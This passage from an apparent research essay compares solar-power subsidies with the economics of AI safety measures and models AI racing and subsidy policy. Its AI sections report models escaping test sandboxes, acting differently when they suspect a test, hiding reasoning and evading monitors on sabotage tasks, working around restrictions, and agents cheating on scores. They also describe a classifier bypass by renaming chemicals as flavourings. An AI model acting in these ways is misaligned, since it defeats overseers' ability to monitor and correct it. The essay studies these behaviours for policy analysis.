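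Kavlak and colleagues also broke down the fall in cost by the activity that produced it, attributing 59 per cent to public and private research, 22 per cent to economies of scale and 7 per cent to experience gained in routine production. Policies that expanded the market, such as feed-in tariffs, account for about 60 per cent of the fall, assuming companies did half the research and these policies were responsible for all of the private research, scale and experience. If private research had achieved nothing, which is unlikely, the figure would be about 30 per cent.

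Progress outside the solar industry contributed less to the fall in cost. Solar manufacturers used silicon that chip makers had rejected, and borrowed their methods for growing crystals and sawing them into slices. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that such outside developments caused at most about 23 per cent of the fall.

This answers only part of the sceptic's argument. The 60 per cent estimate assumes that without subsidies no company would have built a large factory or done its own research, but some customers would have bought panels anyway. Researchers have to estimate how many would have done so.

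*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) estimates how subsidies affected solar installations in 2010–2015, using a model of 15 manufacturers and their customers. Subsidies to customers give manufacturers a reason to innovate, because a company that sells more panels gains more from each improvement that makes them cheaper to produce. Gerarden estimates that without subsidies customers would have installed 51 per cent less solar power, even if the panels had been just as good. The figure rises to 78 per cent when he accounts for manufacturers improving their panels more slowly without subsidies.

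These numbers depend on how well the model describes the companies' decisions. The model covers only one kind of innovation, making panels that convert more sunlight into electricity, which explains between 3 and 32 per cent of the fall in production costs over those years. It also starts in 2010, so it doesn't measure what Japanese and German subsidies had already achieved.

A single programme may add much less. The economist Bradt estimates that a Californian subsidy increased the number of solar installations by only 4 per cent. The effect may have been so small because Californians could also claim a federal tax credit worth 30 per cent of the price. Bradt does find that installers reduced their costs with experience and learned from each other.

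On this evidence, subsidies probably caused well over half of the growth in solar power during its decisive years and a large part of the fall in cost, though nobody knows how much later panels would have become cheap without them. Luck also contributed, since Chinese solar manufacturing might have developed differently if its founders had not studied at an Australian university with one of the world's best solar laboratories.

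Germany got only a small share of the benefit from its solar subsidies. Gerarden calculates that the subsidies led manufacturers to improve their panels, and that 86 per cent of the extra solar power from those improvements was outside Germany. He concludes that governments may need to coordinate their subsidies. But Germany subsidised solar without any such agreement. MacroPolo attributes Germany's policy to worries about energy security, a growing environmental movement and distrust of nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

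ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) argues that Chinese support for manufacturers made standard silicon panels so cheap that promising alternatives could not compete. Some of them survived, and Dardour and colleagues expect panels made with perovskites, a different family of materials, to go on sale soon.

### Nuclear power and carbon capture

Nuclear power also produces electricity without burning fossil fuels, and governments have supported it for longer than solar power, but in several rich countries it has become more expensive. The developers of two new reactors at Vogtle, in the American state of Georgia, expected to spend about $14 billion. They finished the reactors in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, at a cost of more than $30 billion, with the help of $12 billion in federal loan guarantees. A reactor at Flamanville in France took 17 years instead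 of the planned five, and cost about €13 billion instead of €3.3 billion.

Britain offered the builders of its Hinkley Point C power station a guaranteed price for 35 years, the same kind of subsidy that Germany gave to owners of solar panels. The estimated construction cost still rose from £18 billion in 2016 to between £31 billion and £35 billion in 2024, in 2015 prices. A guaranteed price gives a company a reason to build, but it doesn't make the second plant cheaper than the first unless the builders learn something they can use again.

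Nuclear builders have had few chances to do so. Each reactor takes years to build on its own site, often with workers who have never built one, and regulators may require design changes during construction. Repetition does not always lower costs. France built dozens of similar reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, and the later ones cost more than the early ones, although South Korea reported falling costs when it did the same. The French programme succeeded as climate policy, replacing most of the country's fossil-fuelled electricity within about 15 years, but it did not produce a reactor cheap enough to make other countries want to copy it.

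Carbon capture has had less success. Norway has stored carbon dioxide under the North Sea since 1996, but all the world's capture plants can trap only about 50 million tonnes a year, roughly what fossil fuels emit worldwide in half a day. After cancelling its FutureGen project in 2008, the United States gave about $680 million to eight projects at coal-fired plants, but only one, Petra Nova in Texas, ever operated. Petra Nova sold its carbon dioxide to an oil company, which pumped it underground to force out more oil. When the price of oil collapsed in 2020, the owners switched off the equipment for three years.

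A plant that captures its carbon dioxide will always cost more to run than the same plant without capture, because capture takes equipment, labour and often about a fifth of the electricity that a coal-fired plant produces. Better equipment can reduce the extra cost but not eliminate it. As with a chimney filter, the owner needs some other reason to use the technology, such as a customer for the gas, a permanent subsidy, or a tax or law that makes releasing the gas more expensive.

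Norway's project fits this explanation, because the country taxes carbon dioxide from offshore gas fields and storing it was cheaper than paying the tax. Equipment that removes sulphur from power station smoke has the same drawback as carbon capture, but it became common in Japan, Germany and the United States after those governments limited sulphur emissions.

### What the successes had in common

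Factories make solar panels and batteries in very large numbers. If a typical panel produces 500 watts, the 500 gigawatts installed in 2025 amount to about a billion panels, whereas the world has around 440 working nuclear reactors. A panel manufacturer that changes its process risks losing a batch of panels rather than a power station. It can see the result within weeks and use what it learns on the next million panels.

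Small units also let an industry start with customers who will pay a high price for a small quantity, as satellite owners did for solar cells and camcorder owners did for batteries. Nuclear reactors are not sold in sizes small enough for such uses. Large machines can become cheaper too, as offshore wind turbines did, although they are now taller than most skyscrapers. Factories produce their parts in series, and a wind farm contains dozens of identical turbines.

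Costs also depend on the site. Dardour and colleagues find that electricity from new hydropower plants cost 41 per cent more in 2025 than in 2010, and geothermal power, which uses heat from underground, cost 53 per cent more. Developers have to design each dam or well for its site, and they tend to use the best sites first. These industries also had access to general technical progress, which is another reason to doubt that such progress explains the fall in the price of solar power.

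Solar panels and batteries are useful to buyers whether or not they care about climate change. A household gets electricity, and a driver gets a car that costs less to run. Once prices fell far enough, people kept buying these products for ordinary commercial reasons, even in countries whose governments cared little about emissions.

### What happened to emissions

Cheap clean power has slowed the growth of emissions but has not yet produced a lasting fall. Emissions from fossil fuels rose by an average of 0.9 per cent a year over the past decade and reached a record in 2025, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. It would be the first annual fall since the pandemic year of 2020.

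Much of that fall comes from war rather than technology. The conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which made oil expensive, and emissions from oil are likely to drop by 1.9 per cent. Coal emissions are still rising, by 0.6 per cent. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives an uncertainty range for the overall projection, from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise. Glen Peters, one of the scientists, warned that "a drop in emissions in one year is not a peak".

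Clean energy can grow quickly without replacing any fossil fuel if total demand grows too. Suppose the world uses 100 units of energy, 20 of them clean and 80 from fossil fuels. Over the next year demand rises by 3 per cent, to 103 units, and clean energy by 10 per cent, to 22. Fossil fuels then have to supply 81 units, one more than before, although clean energy grew more than three times as fast as demand. In general, fossil fuel use falls only if:

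*s · g > d*

Here *s* is the clean share of energy, *g* is the growth rate of clean energy and *d* is the growth rate of demand. If clean energy grows by 10 per cent a year and demand by 3 per cent, the clean share has to exceed 30 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that takes between six and seven years.

CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising demand would otherwise add. This is similar to the example, where clean energy covers two-thirds of the growth in demand. Emissions trends differ widely between countries. Forty economies, which produce 26 per cent of fossil emissions, cut their emissions significantly over the past decade while growing richer, up from 22 economies in the decade before. But India's emissions are likely to rise by 4.4 per cent this year.

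Old plants also slow the change. A power company choosing between a new solar farm and a new coal-fired plant will pick the solar farm if it is cheaper. But to replace an existing coal-fired plant, the solar farm has to cost less than the coal and upkeep alone, because the owner has already spent the money on construction. Cheap electricity does little for a steelworks or an aircraft that cannot yet run on it. A carbon price would make old plants and fuels less attractive, which is why most of the economic models discussed earlier combine one with subsidies.

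### The American subsidies of 2022

The largest subsidy programme without a carbon price was the United States' Inflation Reduction Act, which passed in August 2022 without any Republican votes in Congress. It offered tax credits for building solar and wind farms, buying electric cars, making batteries and capturing carbon. Early official estimates put the cost of its energy and climate measures at nearly $400 billion over ten years. Later estimates were much higher because most of the credits had no overall limit.

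Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act expected its spending to protect it from repeal. Companies announced most of their new factories in Republican districts, and in March 2025 about twenty House Republicans asked their leaders not to remove the law's tax credits abruptly. A few months later, nearly all of them voted for a budget law that did much of what they had warned against. It ended the credits for electric cars in September 2025 and for household solar panels at the end of the year. Large solar and wind projects could still qualify if construction began by early July 2026 or they were running by the end of 2027.

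Congress kept the credits for large batteries, nuclear power, geothermal power and carbon capture, but added restrictions on Chinese suppliers for some of them. Solar and wind power lost the most, but they could manage without subsidies better than carbon capture, which depends on its credit for every tonne it captures.

Congress cut the programme back within three years, and an early end matters most for a technology that isn't yet cheap. Dardour and colleagues report that worldwide investment in clean-technology factories has fallen by about half since 2023, and they blame both the American repeal and China's efforts to close surplus solar factories. But an American developer who has lost the tax credit still benefits from the knowledge gained through decades of earlier research and production. Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* reports that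 panel prices have fallen 75 per cent since 2017.

Solar power has survived subsidy cuts before. The United States reduced its support in the 1980s, Japan ended its rebates in 2005 and Germany sharply cut its feed-in tariffs in 2012, but each time customers in other countries kept manufacturers in business.

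## Which AI safety measures could become cheap enough to be adopted without pressure?

People kept buying solar panels after subsidies ended because the panels had become cheap and buyers wanted electricity anyway. A company pays to invent an AI safety measure only once, but using it continues to require extra computation or cause refused requests, slower releases or poorer performance.

Suppose a developer spends £20 million on inventing a safeguard and then applies it to 10 billion requests, at 0.1p each. The research works out at 0.2p a request, so the safeguard costs 0.3p in total. In general, the cost per use is:

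*c = F/n + r*

A safeguard has a one-off cost and a recurring cost each time it is used. If a government pays for the research and publishes the results, developers avoid the one-off cost but still pay the recurring one. If a request otherwise costs 1p to answer and the safeguard costs 0.1p per use, it adds 10 per cent to the bill. Further research can also reduce the recurring cost if it finds a cheaper way to do the same job.

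Even 10 per cent might be too much in a competitive market, according to Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which he wrote while working at OpenAI, because customers can easily switch to another company's model. He measures lost performance by the computing power needed to make up for it. If a model has to answer every question twice so that the company can pick the better answer, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four attempts at a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30 per cent. (Leike writes 40, but one of the four attempts would have happened anyway.)

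### Safety that improves the product

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could continue almost any text but often ignored what its user wanted. OpenAI hired people to write good answers and compare answers the model wrote, then trained the model to produce the kind they preferred. The training made even a much smaller model more useful than the original. Leike reports that people preferred a version of the trained model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

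It also lowered some translation and question-answering scores, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. Leike guesses that InstructGPT cost roughly 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3. The work took about nine months the first time, and three months once the company had the tools and data. OpenAI used the method again for ChatGPT, and its competitors adopted it for their own assistants, because it made a better product.

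However, human feedback improves only what people can judge, and Leike expects to need other methods once models do work too hard for people to evaluate. The comparison with GPT-3 also left out refusals, which customers dislike. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and became more popular, though they differed in other ways too.

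Some newer safety features also benefit the customer directly. A company that lets an AI system read its email wants the system to ignore malicious instructions hidden in messages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists such instructions much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless requests.

Customers also want a system to stay within its permissions. Anthropic tested this in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping from a closed test environment. Claude Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 39 per cent of the scenarios, and its successor Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was in a test more often than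 earlier models did, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

### A safeguard that became much cheaper

A company has less to gain from refusing a customer who wants to make a chemical weapon, because the victims would mostly be other people. Anthropic blocks such requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported that their classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and the share of requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype had refused far more requests.

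A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a much cheaper design. The older classifiers checked questions and answers separately, so an attacker could get past them by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings. A single classifier that reads both together catches more of these tricks but costs 50% more to run.

To reduce the cost, the Anthropic team put a cheap check in front of it. A model produces internal signals as it writes, and a simple formula called a probe can scan them for signs of danger at almost no cost. The probe sends only about 5.5 per cent of conversations on to the expensive classifier. The team paid people to attack each version:

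| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Share of requests refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1 per cent to the cost of computation. On a bill of £100 million, that is £1 million instead of nearly £24 million. Anthropic also says that refusals fell from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the older classifiers in the table refused only 0.073 per cent, so the new design accounts for little of that fall. The table also doesn't prove that the final system is the most secure, because testers would have expected to find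 only 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts even if it were no more secure than the version before it.

Anthropic paid for this research itself and published the method, so the results don't show that the research needed a subsidy. They are still good evidence that research can greatly reduce a recurring cost.

A safety measure that imposes little burden now may impose more as models improve. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) suggests treating the safety tax as varying with a technology's capability. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model was good enough at biology to seriously help someone develop a biological weapon, so Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model.

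Retraining the classifier cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In November, Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1, but it still blocked most biology research. Even better classifiers will block some harmless work, because it can look the same as harmful work. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. Anthropic addresses this by checking who is asking and giving approved biologists wider access.

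Checking for misuse costs less after the model has answered. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude rates each conversation for signs of harm, which takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the text. The ratings flag 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations would produce 78 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Someone still has to sort through these flags, and the user has already received the answer by then.

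### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, so people or other AI systems can check it for signs of deception. In 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote a position paper that called this check valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. The check works only while models keep doing their important reasoning in words and writing it down honestly.

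In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what it writes. Forkast reports that the score on OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 per cent. When testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, including on some sabotage tasks.

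OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But this drop is less reassuring when the model has also become harder to monitor.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a more efficient design called a looped transformer. Such a model runs its calculations through the same layers several times, so it can do more of its reasoning without producing text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about rivals taking the design so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

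OpenAI's overview does not give a figure for how much computation a less readable design would save. If such a design did the same work with 20 per cent less, a company that kept the readable one would pay 25 per cent more for computation than rivals that switched. Research might make readable reasoning less important by finding other ways to inspect a model, such as better probes. Until then, each company has a reason to choose the cheaper design. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, which would be coordination rather than a subsidy.

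OpenAI has also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use Astra with tools such as a web browser, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Monitors that use less compute could reduce that cost, as they did for Anthropic's classifiers.

### Time that money cannot buy back

Testing delays a release, and money can prevent only some of the delay. A company can run a thousand short tests at once on rented computers, but if a fault appears only after a model has worked for a week, a test must run for at least a week to find it. If a new model would bring in £50 million a week, six weeks of testing would postpone £300 million of sales, and some customers might go to a competitor in the meantime.

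Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment work, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. It also moved dozens of employees from model development to safety projects. Its shares rose 8 per cent, so investors do not seem to have been alarmed, but one price movement is weak evidence about the long-term cost.

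A company can sometimes avoid a delay by accepting a different drawback. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. It released the model sooner by letting it refuse far more questions than necessary.

### Reserving expensive safety for dangerous tasks

A company may be able to afford even a very expensive measure if it rarely has to use it. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, argues that developers could get much or most of the available benefit by reserving costly, specialised AI systems for the less than 1 per cent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If a share *f* of tasks costs *m* times as much as usual, the average cost rises by:

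*f · (m − 1)*

If 1 per cent of tasks cost ten times as much, the average cost rises by 9 per cent. If 0.1 per cent cost a hundred times as much, it rises by 9.9 per cent. If 1 per cent cost a hundred times as much, it almost doubles.

Developers would have to know which tasks to protect. Gooen thinks some are fairly obvious, such as developing a new AI model or moving a large company's database. Companies could also arrange their work so that only a few trusted systems handle the dangerous steps, just as they let only a few employees use the bank account. Anthropic's classifiers already save money in a similar way, by sending only suspicious conversations to the expensive check, but Anthropic can specify in advance which subjects to flag.

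Suppose 1 per cent of tasks are dangerous, and a screening system sends 90 per cent of them to a safer but more expensive system, along with 5 per cent of the harmless ones. The expensive system then handles 5.85 per cent of all tasks. If it costs ten times as much per task as the usual system, the average cost rises by about 53 per cent, compared with 9 per cent under perfect screening, and a tenth of the dangerous tasks still get no extra protection. If nobody can tell which tasks are dangerous, protecting a random 1 per cent of tasks removes at most about 1 per cent of the risk, while protecting every task makes the whole service ten times as expensive.

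Some dangers come from what the model does rather than from the task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted a form it should not have. An attacker can also split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces, and a misaligned model might wait to misbehave until it gets a task without extra safeguards. Gooen accepts that the argument fails if risk is spread too widely across tasks, but does not expect it to be.

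An average increase of 9 per cent is also close to the level that Leike thinks could drive customers away. A bank may pay ten times as much for a system that is less likely to corrupt its accounts, because it would bear the loss. It has less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm others.

The extra cost of a safer AI system matters less when the system does safety research inside a company, where it does not compete for customers. In Leike's example, AI-run safety research would cost 1 per cent as much as developing the next model. If a safer system made that research eleven times as expensive, it would still cost only 11 per cent as much as the model.

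### Cheaper safety research

AI systems can already do some of this research. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used teams of five AI agents to fix ten known faults in small, freely available models. The faults included deception, revealing private information and agreeing with users who are wrong.

Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it for about half an hour on one graphics processor. It repeated this for up to 48 hours, seeing the score after each attempt. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, so the search selected for fixes that did little harm to performance.

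For all ten faults, the leading method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents found a better method than the best human proposal for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

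Running five agents for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the hardware used for training, compared with $1,200 for one human researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour.

The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes a lucky score more likely. The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score, but none of the reported methods came from cheating.

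Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on their alignment tests, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

The agents can fix only faults that somebody has noticed and can measure. Chen and colleagues warn that some faults may appear only during work that lasts for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and safety might improve more slowly than capability. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, are more worried about research that is hard to check. Even if the AI systems doing the research don't sabotage it, they may make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and a company could wrongly conclude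 that its next model is safe.

If agents can search for fixes cheaply, research funders may do more good by paying for better tests of dangerous behaviour than for more ideas. Such a test is a public good if its designers publish it.

### Which measures resemble solar panels?

Like solar power, AI models trained to follow instructions, ignore hidden commands and stay within their permissions appeal even to customers who never think about catastrophes, so companies compete to provide them. Public research could speed up the work, but companies would probably do much of it anyway.

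Classifiers that guard against misuse were once expensive to run, like carbon capture, but research has since removed most of that cost. A company now needs only a small reason to use them, such as concern for its reputation. But a company with no such reason still saves a little money by leaving them out, and can attract customers whom its competitors refuse. Classifiers also do little to prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download, because users can run it without them.

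If models with less readable reasoning remain cheaper to run, readable reasoning will resemble carbon capture, because the developer pays more while most of the benefit goes to people who would suffer if the model misbehaved. Safeguards that also block useful biology research have the same drawback, as does waiting for long tests to finish, and better technology can remove only part of the cost of these measures. Most developers will probably need a continuing payment, a legal requirement or an agreement with their rivals before they accept the remaining cost.

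## Does cheaper safety make a race to build AI safer?

A developer that adopts a cheap safeguard may still run as much risk as before, because it can use the extra protection to build something more powerful. This is an example of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. Similarly, a driver with a seat belt may drive faster, and a cyclist with a helmet may ride closer to traffic. According to Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds tools for studying competition in AI, risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of seat belts and helmets without eliminating it. But a developer that takes more risk may overtake its rivals, which is a larger gain than the few minutes a driver saves by speeding.

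### How a breakthrough can leave the risk unchanged

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out the problem in a 2022 working paper, and Modeling Cooperation turned their model into an interactive website. In the model, more powerful systems are more dangerous, so each developer has to trade safety against performance. A breakthrough in safety research makes a system of any given performance safer. It also lets developers build a more powerful system at the same risk as before, and competition gives them a reason to do so.

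A simplified race shows how the whole benefit can disappear. Suppose two companies compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined performance. A company with performance *p* has a *p/m* chance of causing a disaster, where *m* is the performance at which disaster would be certain. If either company causes one, nobody gets the prize. A company whose rival has performance *q* therefore wins with probability:

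*(1 − p/m) · (1 − q/m) · p/(p + q)*

If both companies do what is best for themselves, each sets its performance at a third of *m* and so runs a 33 per cent risk of causing a disaster. Suppose *m* is 300, so both choose a performance of 100. A breakthrough then doubles *m* to 600. Each company's risk would halve if performance stayed at 100, but both now do best by raising it to 200, which keeps the risk at 33 per cent. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 56 per cent both before and after the breakthrough.

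The pattern is the same when the companies fear disaster. If a disaster also did each company as much harm as the prize is worth, each would choose a risk of 14 per cent instead of 33. But a breakthrough that doubled *m* would again lead both to double their performance, and the risk would stay at 14 per cent.

The benefit survives if developers cannot easily increase performance any further. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary. Suppose that neither company in the example can go above 150, whatever risk it accepts:

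| Safety breakthrough | *m* | Performance of each company | Risk from each company | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 | 33% | 56% |
| Small | 450 | 150 | 33% | 56% |
| Medium | 600 | 150 | 25% | 44% |
| Large | 3,000 | 150 | 5% | 10% |

The small breakthrough does not reduce the risk, because the companies use all of it to reach the limit. Any improvement beyond that point does reduce the risk, so a modest subsidy could fail even if a much larger one would work.

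Modeling Cooperation concludes that developers that care little about safety may already be moving as fast as they can, in which case better safety technology makes their systems safer. Somewhat careful developers have held back, so they can still speed up, and only the largest breakthroughs are certain to make their systems safer.

AI developers probably do not stay at such a limit for long, because better chips and algorithms keep raising it. Safety research may raise it too, as training with human feedback did. The model omits this effect. When safety research does raise the limit, Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation, though less than among developers far from the limit.

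A safety breakthrough can even increase the total risk in the model, but only if it works equally well at every level of performance and the race has a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Complete compensation, where companies take enough extra risk to cancel the whole safety gain, is also an extreme case. It occurs in the simplified race because extra performance costs nothing there, so companies use as much as the risk allows, while real developers have to pay for it.

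### What happens when computing power gets cheaper

Jensen and colleagues include this cost. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety, *X_s*, and performance, *X_p*. Its performance is:

*p = B · X_p^β*

*B* and *β* describe how productive the performance work is. The odds that the developer does not cause a disaster follow the formula from the first section, *s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)*, in which *θ* measures how quickly safety falls as performance rises. Putting the two formulas together gives:

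*s = (A / B^θ) · X_s^α · X_p^(−θβ)*

If a subsidy lets the developer buy *k* times as much computing power for both purposes, *s* changes by a factor of:

*k^(α − θβ)*

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the developer buys four times as much computing power. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds of a safe outcome rise by a factor of 1.41. Odds of 9 to 1, a 90 per cent chance of safety, become 12.7 to 1, or about 93 per cent. If *θ* is 1.5, the odds fall to 0.71 of what they were, or 6.4 to 1, which is about 86 per cent, even though the developer uses four times as much computing power on safety.

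This calculation keeps the division between safety and performance fixed, but developers can change it. Jensen and colleagues therefore had a computer find the point at which no developer gains by changing its plans. For identical developers, dearer computing power makes a safe outcome more likely if *θ* is greater than *α/β*, and cheaper computing power does so if *θ* is smaller. (The paper's introduction states the condition the other way round, but the formula and the detailed results agree with the version here.)

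Nobody knows the value of *θ* for the most advanced systems. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that, as models grew, training them to be helpful and training them to be harmless improved at similar rates. That is mildly encouraging, but those models were far weaker than today's and could not have evaded a monitor or planned an attack.

Money that pays only for safety work does better, because it does not directly buy performance. In the example with *θ* at 1.5, quadrupling *X_s* alone doubles the odds of a safe outcome. The developer would have to multiply *X_p* by about 2.5 to cancel that gain, or by 16 if *θ* were 0.5.

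### Which developer to subsidise

A government could also subsidise computing power for only one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The other developers can no longer compete, so the favoured one can stop rushing and use its computing power to improve safety. But this works only if the developer has no other reason to hurry. If it values performance for its own sake, it may not slow down even with a safe lead. The policy would also give one company a publicly funded monopoly.

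It is harder to decide who should receive a smaller subsidy. Jensen and colleagues consider two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same effort, and a subsidy that halves the price of computing power for the recipient. If performance makes safety much harder (*θ* is high), it is better to subsidise the leader than the laggard. The leader gets further ahead and feels less pressure, whereas helping the laggard would narrow the gap and make both cut corners on safety. At the highest values of *θ*, however, it is best to give no subsidy.

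If *θ* is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety. Subsidising the leader then leaves the laggard so far behind that it cuts corners on safety to catch up. If either developer could cause a disaster, subsidising the laggard is safer.

Subsidising the more careful developer can increase the risk of disaster, because its rival may take more risks to keep up and the careful developer may not become safe enough to make up for that. If the rival receives the subsidy instead, it has less need to take risks, and the careful developer will not give up much safety to catch up. Subsidising the careful developer is reliably better only if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. If a developer is instead more careful because it would lose more in a disaster, it is often better to subsidise its less careful rival.

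Jensen and colleagues tested these claims on many combinations of numbers but did not prove them. More generally, they argue that a government can't learn much about ordinary cases from cases with very large subsidies or very unequal developers. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the paper, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising, and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

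### Paying for results instead of effort

Jensen examined that idea in later work with Trager and Emery-Xu. His summary, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares three policies. A government could subsidise only safety research, subsidise all of a developer's spending if an auditor certifies that its plans meet a safety standard, or penalise developers that fail the audit. All three do better than cheap computing power that developers can use as they like. The two policies that use audits can be significantly more effective than subsidies for safety research, in both the safety they produce and their cost.

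One likely reason is that developers can easily move money between budgets. Suppose a developer already spends £10 million a year on safety, and the government offers to pay half. The developer can keep doing £10 million of safety work and spend the £5 million it saves on performance. The subsidy has paid for capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, even though all the public money went to safety. If the developer receives the money only when its finished system meets a standard, it cannot shift spending this way without losing the subsidy.

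The auditor has to judge how safe the developer will be after it receives the money. A careful developer may become less careful once it has more to spend, and a rival that receives nothing may become reckless. A certified subsidy avoids both problems, because the developer still has to meet the standard and the rival can qualify too. But it requires auditors who can tell whether a system is safe. If they can check only how much a company spends or how many tests it runs, the policy again pays for effort rather than safety.

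Developers might welcome penalties. Suppose two developers each earn 5 if both are careful and 2 if both are reckless. If only one is reckless, it earns 7 and the careful one earns 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each earns more by being reckless whatever the other does, so both end up with 2. A fine of 3 for recklessness reduces a reckless developer's earnings to 4 if the other is careful and −1 if both are reckless. Both developers are then careful and earn 5, and neither pays the fine. Jensen adds that developers may prefer a heavier fine if that is what it takes to stop their rivals from cheating.

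### How much of the benefit a race takes back

These models predict the likely direction of the change in risk, but not its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a preprint from November, estimates the size. In its model, three companies start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and develop it until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 50 per cent of its computing power to make its systems more capable, 5 per cent to make them safer, and the rest to serve customers. Development takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe.

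The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan uses them as an illustration, not an estimate of the real danger.

In the model, the danger at any moment depends on how capable the systems are, how fast they are improving and how much the companies know about safety. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 per cent. Companies that move more slowly learn more before they reach the most dangerous stages, but they also spend more time at each stage.

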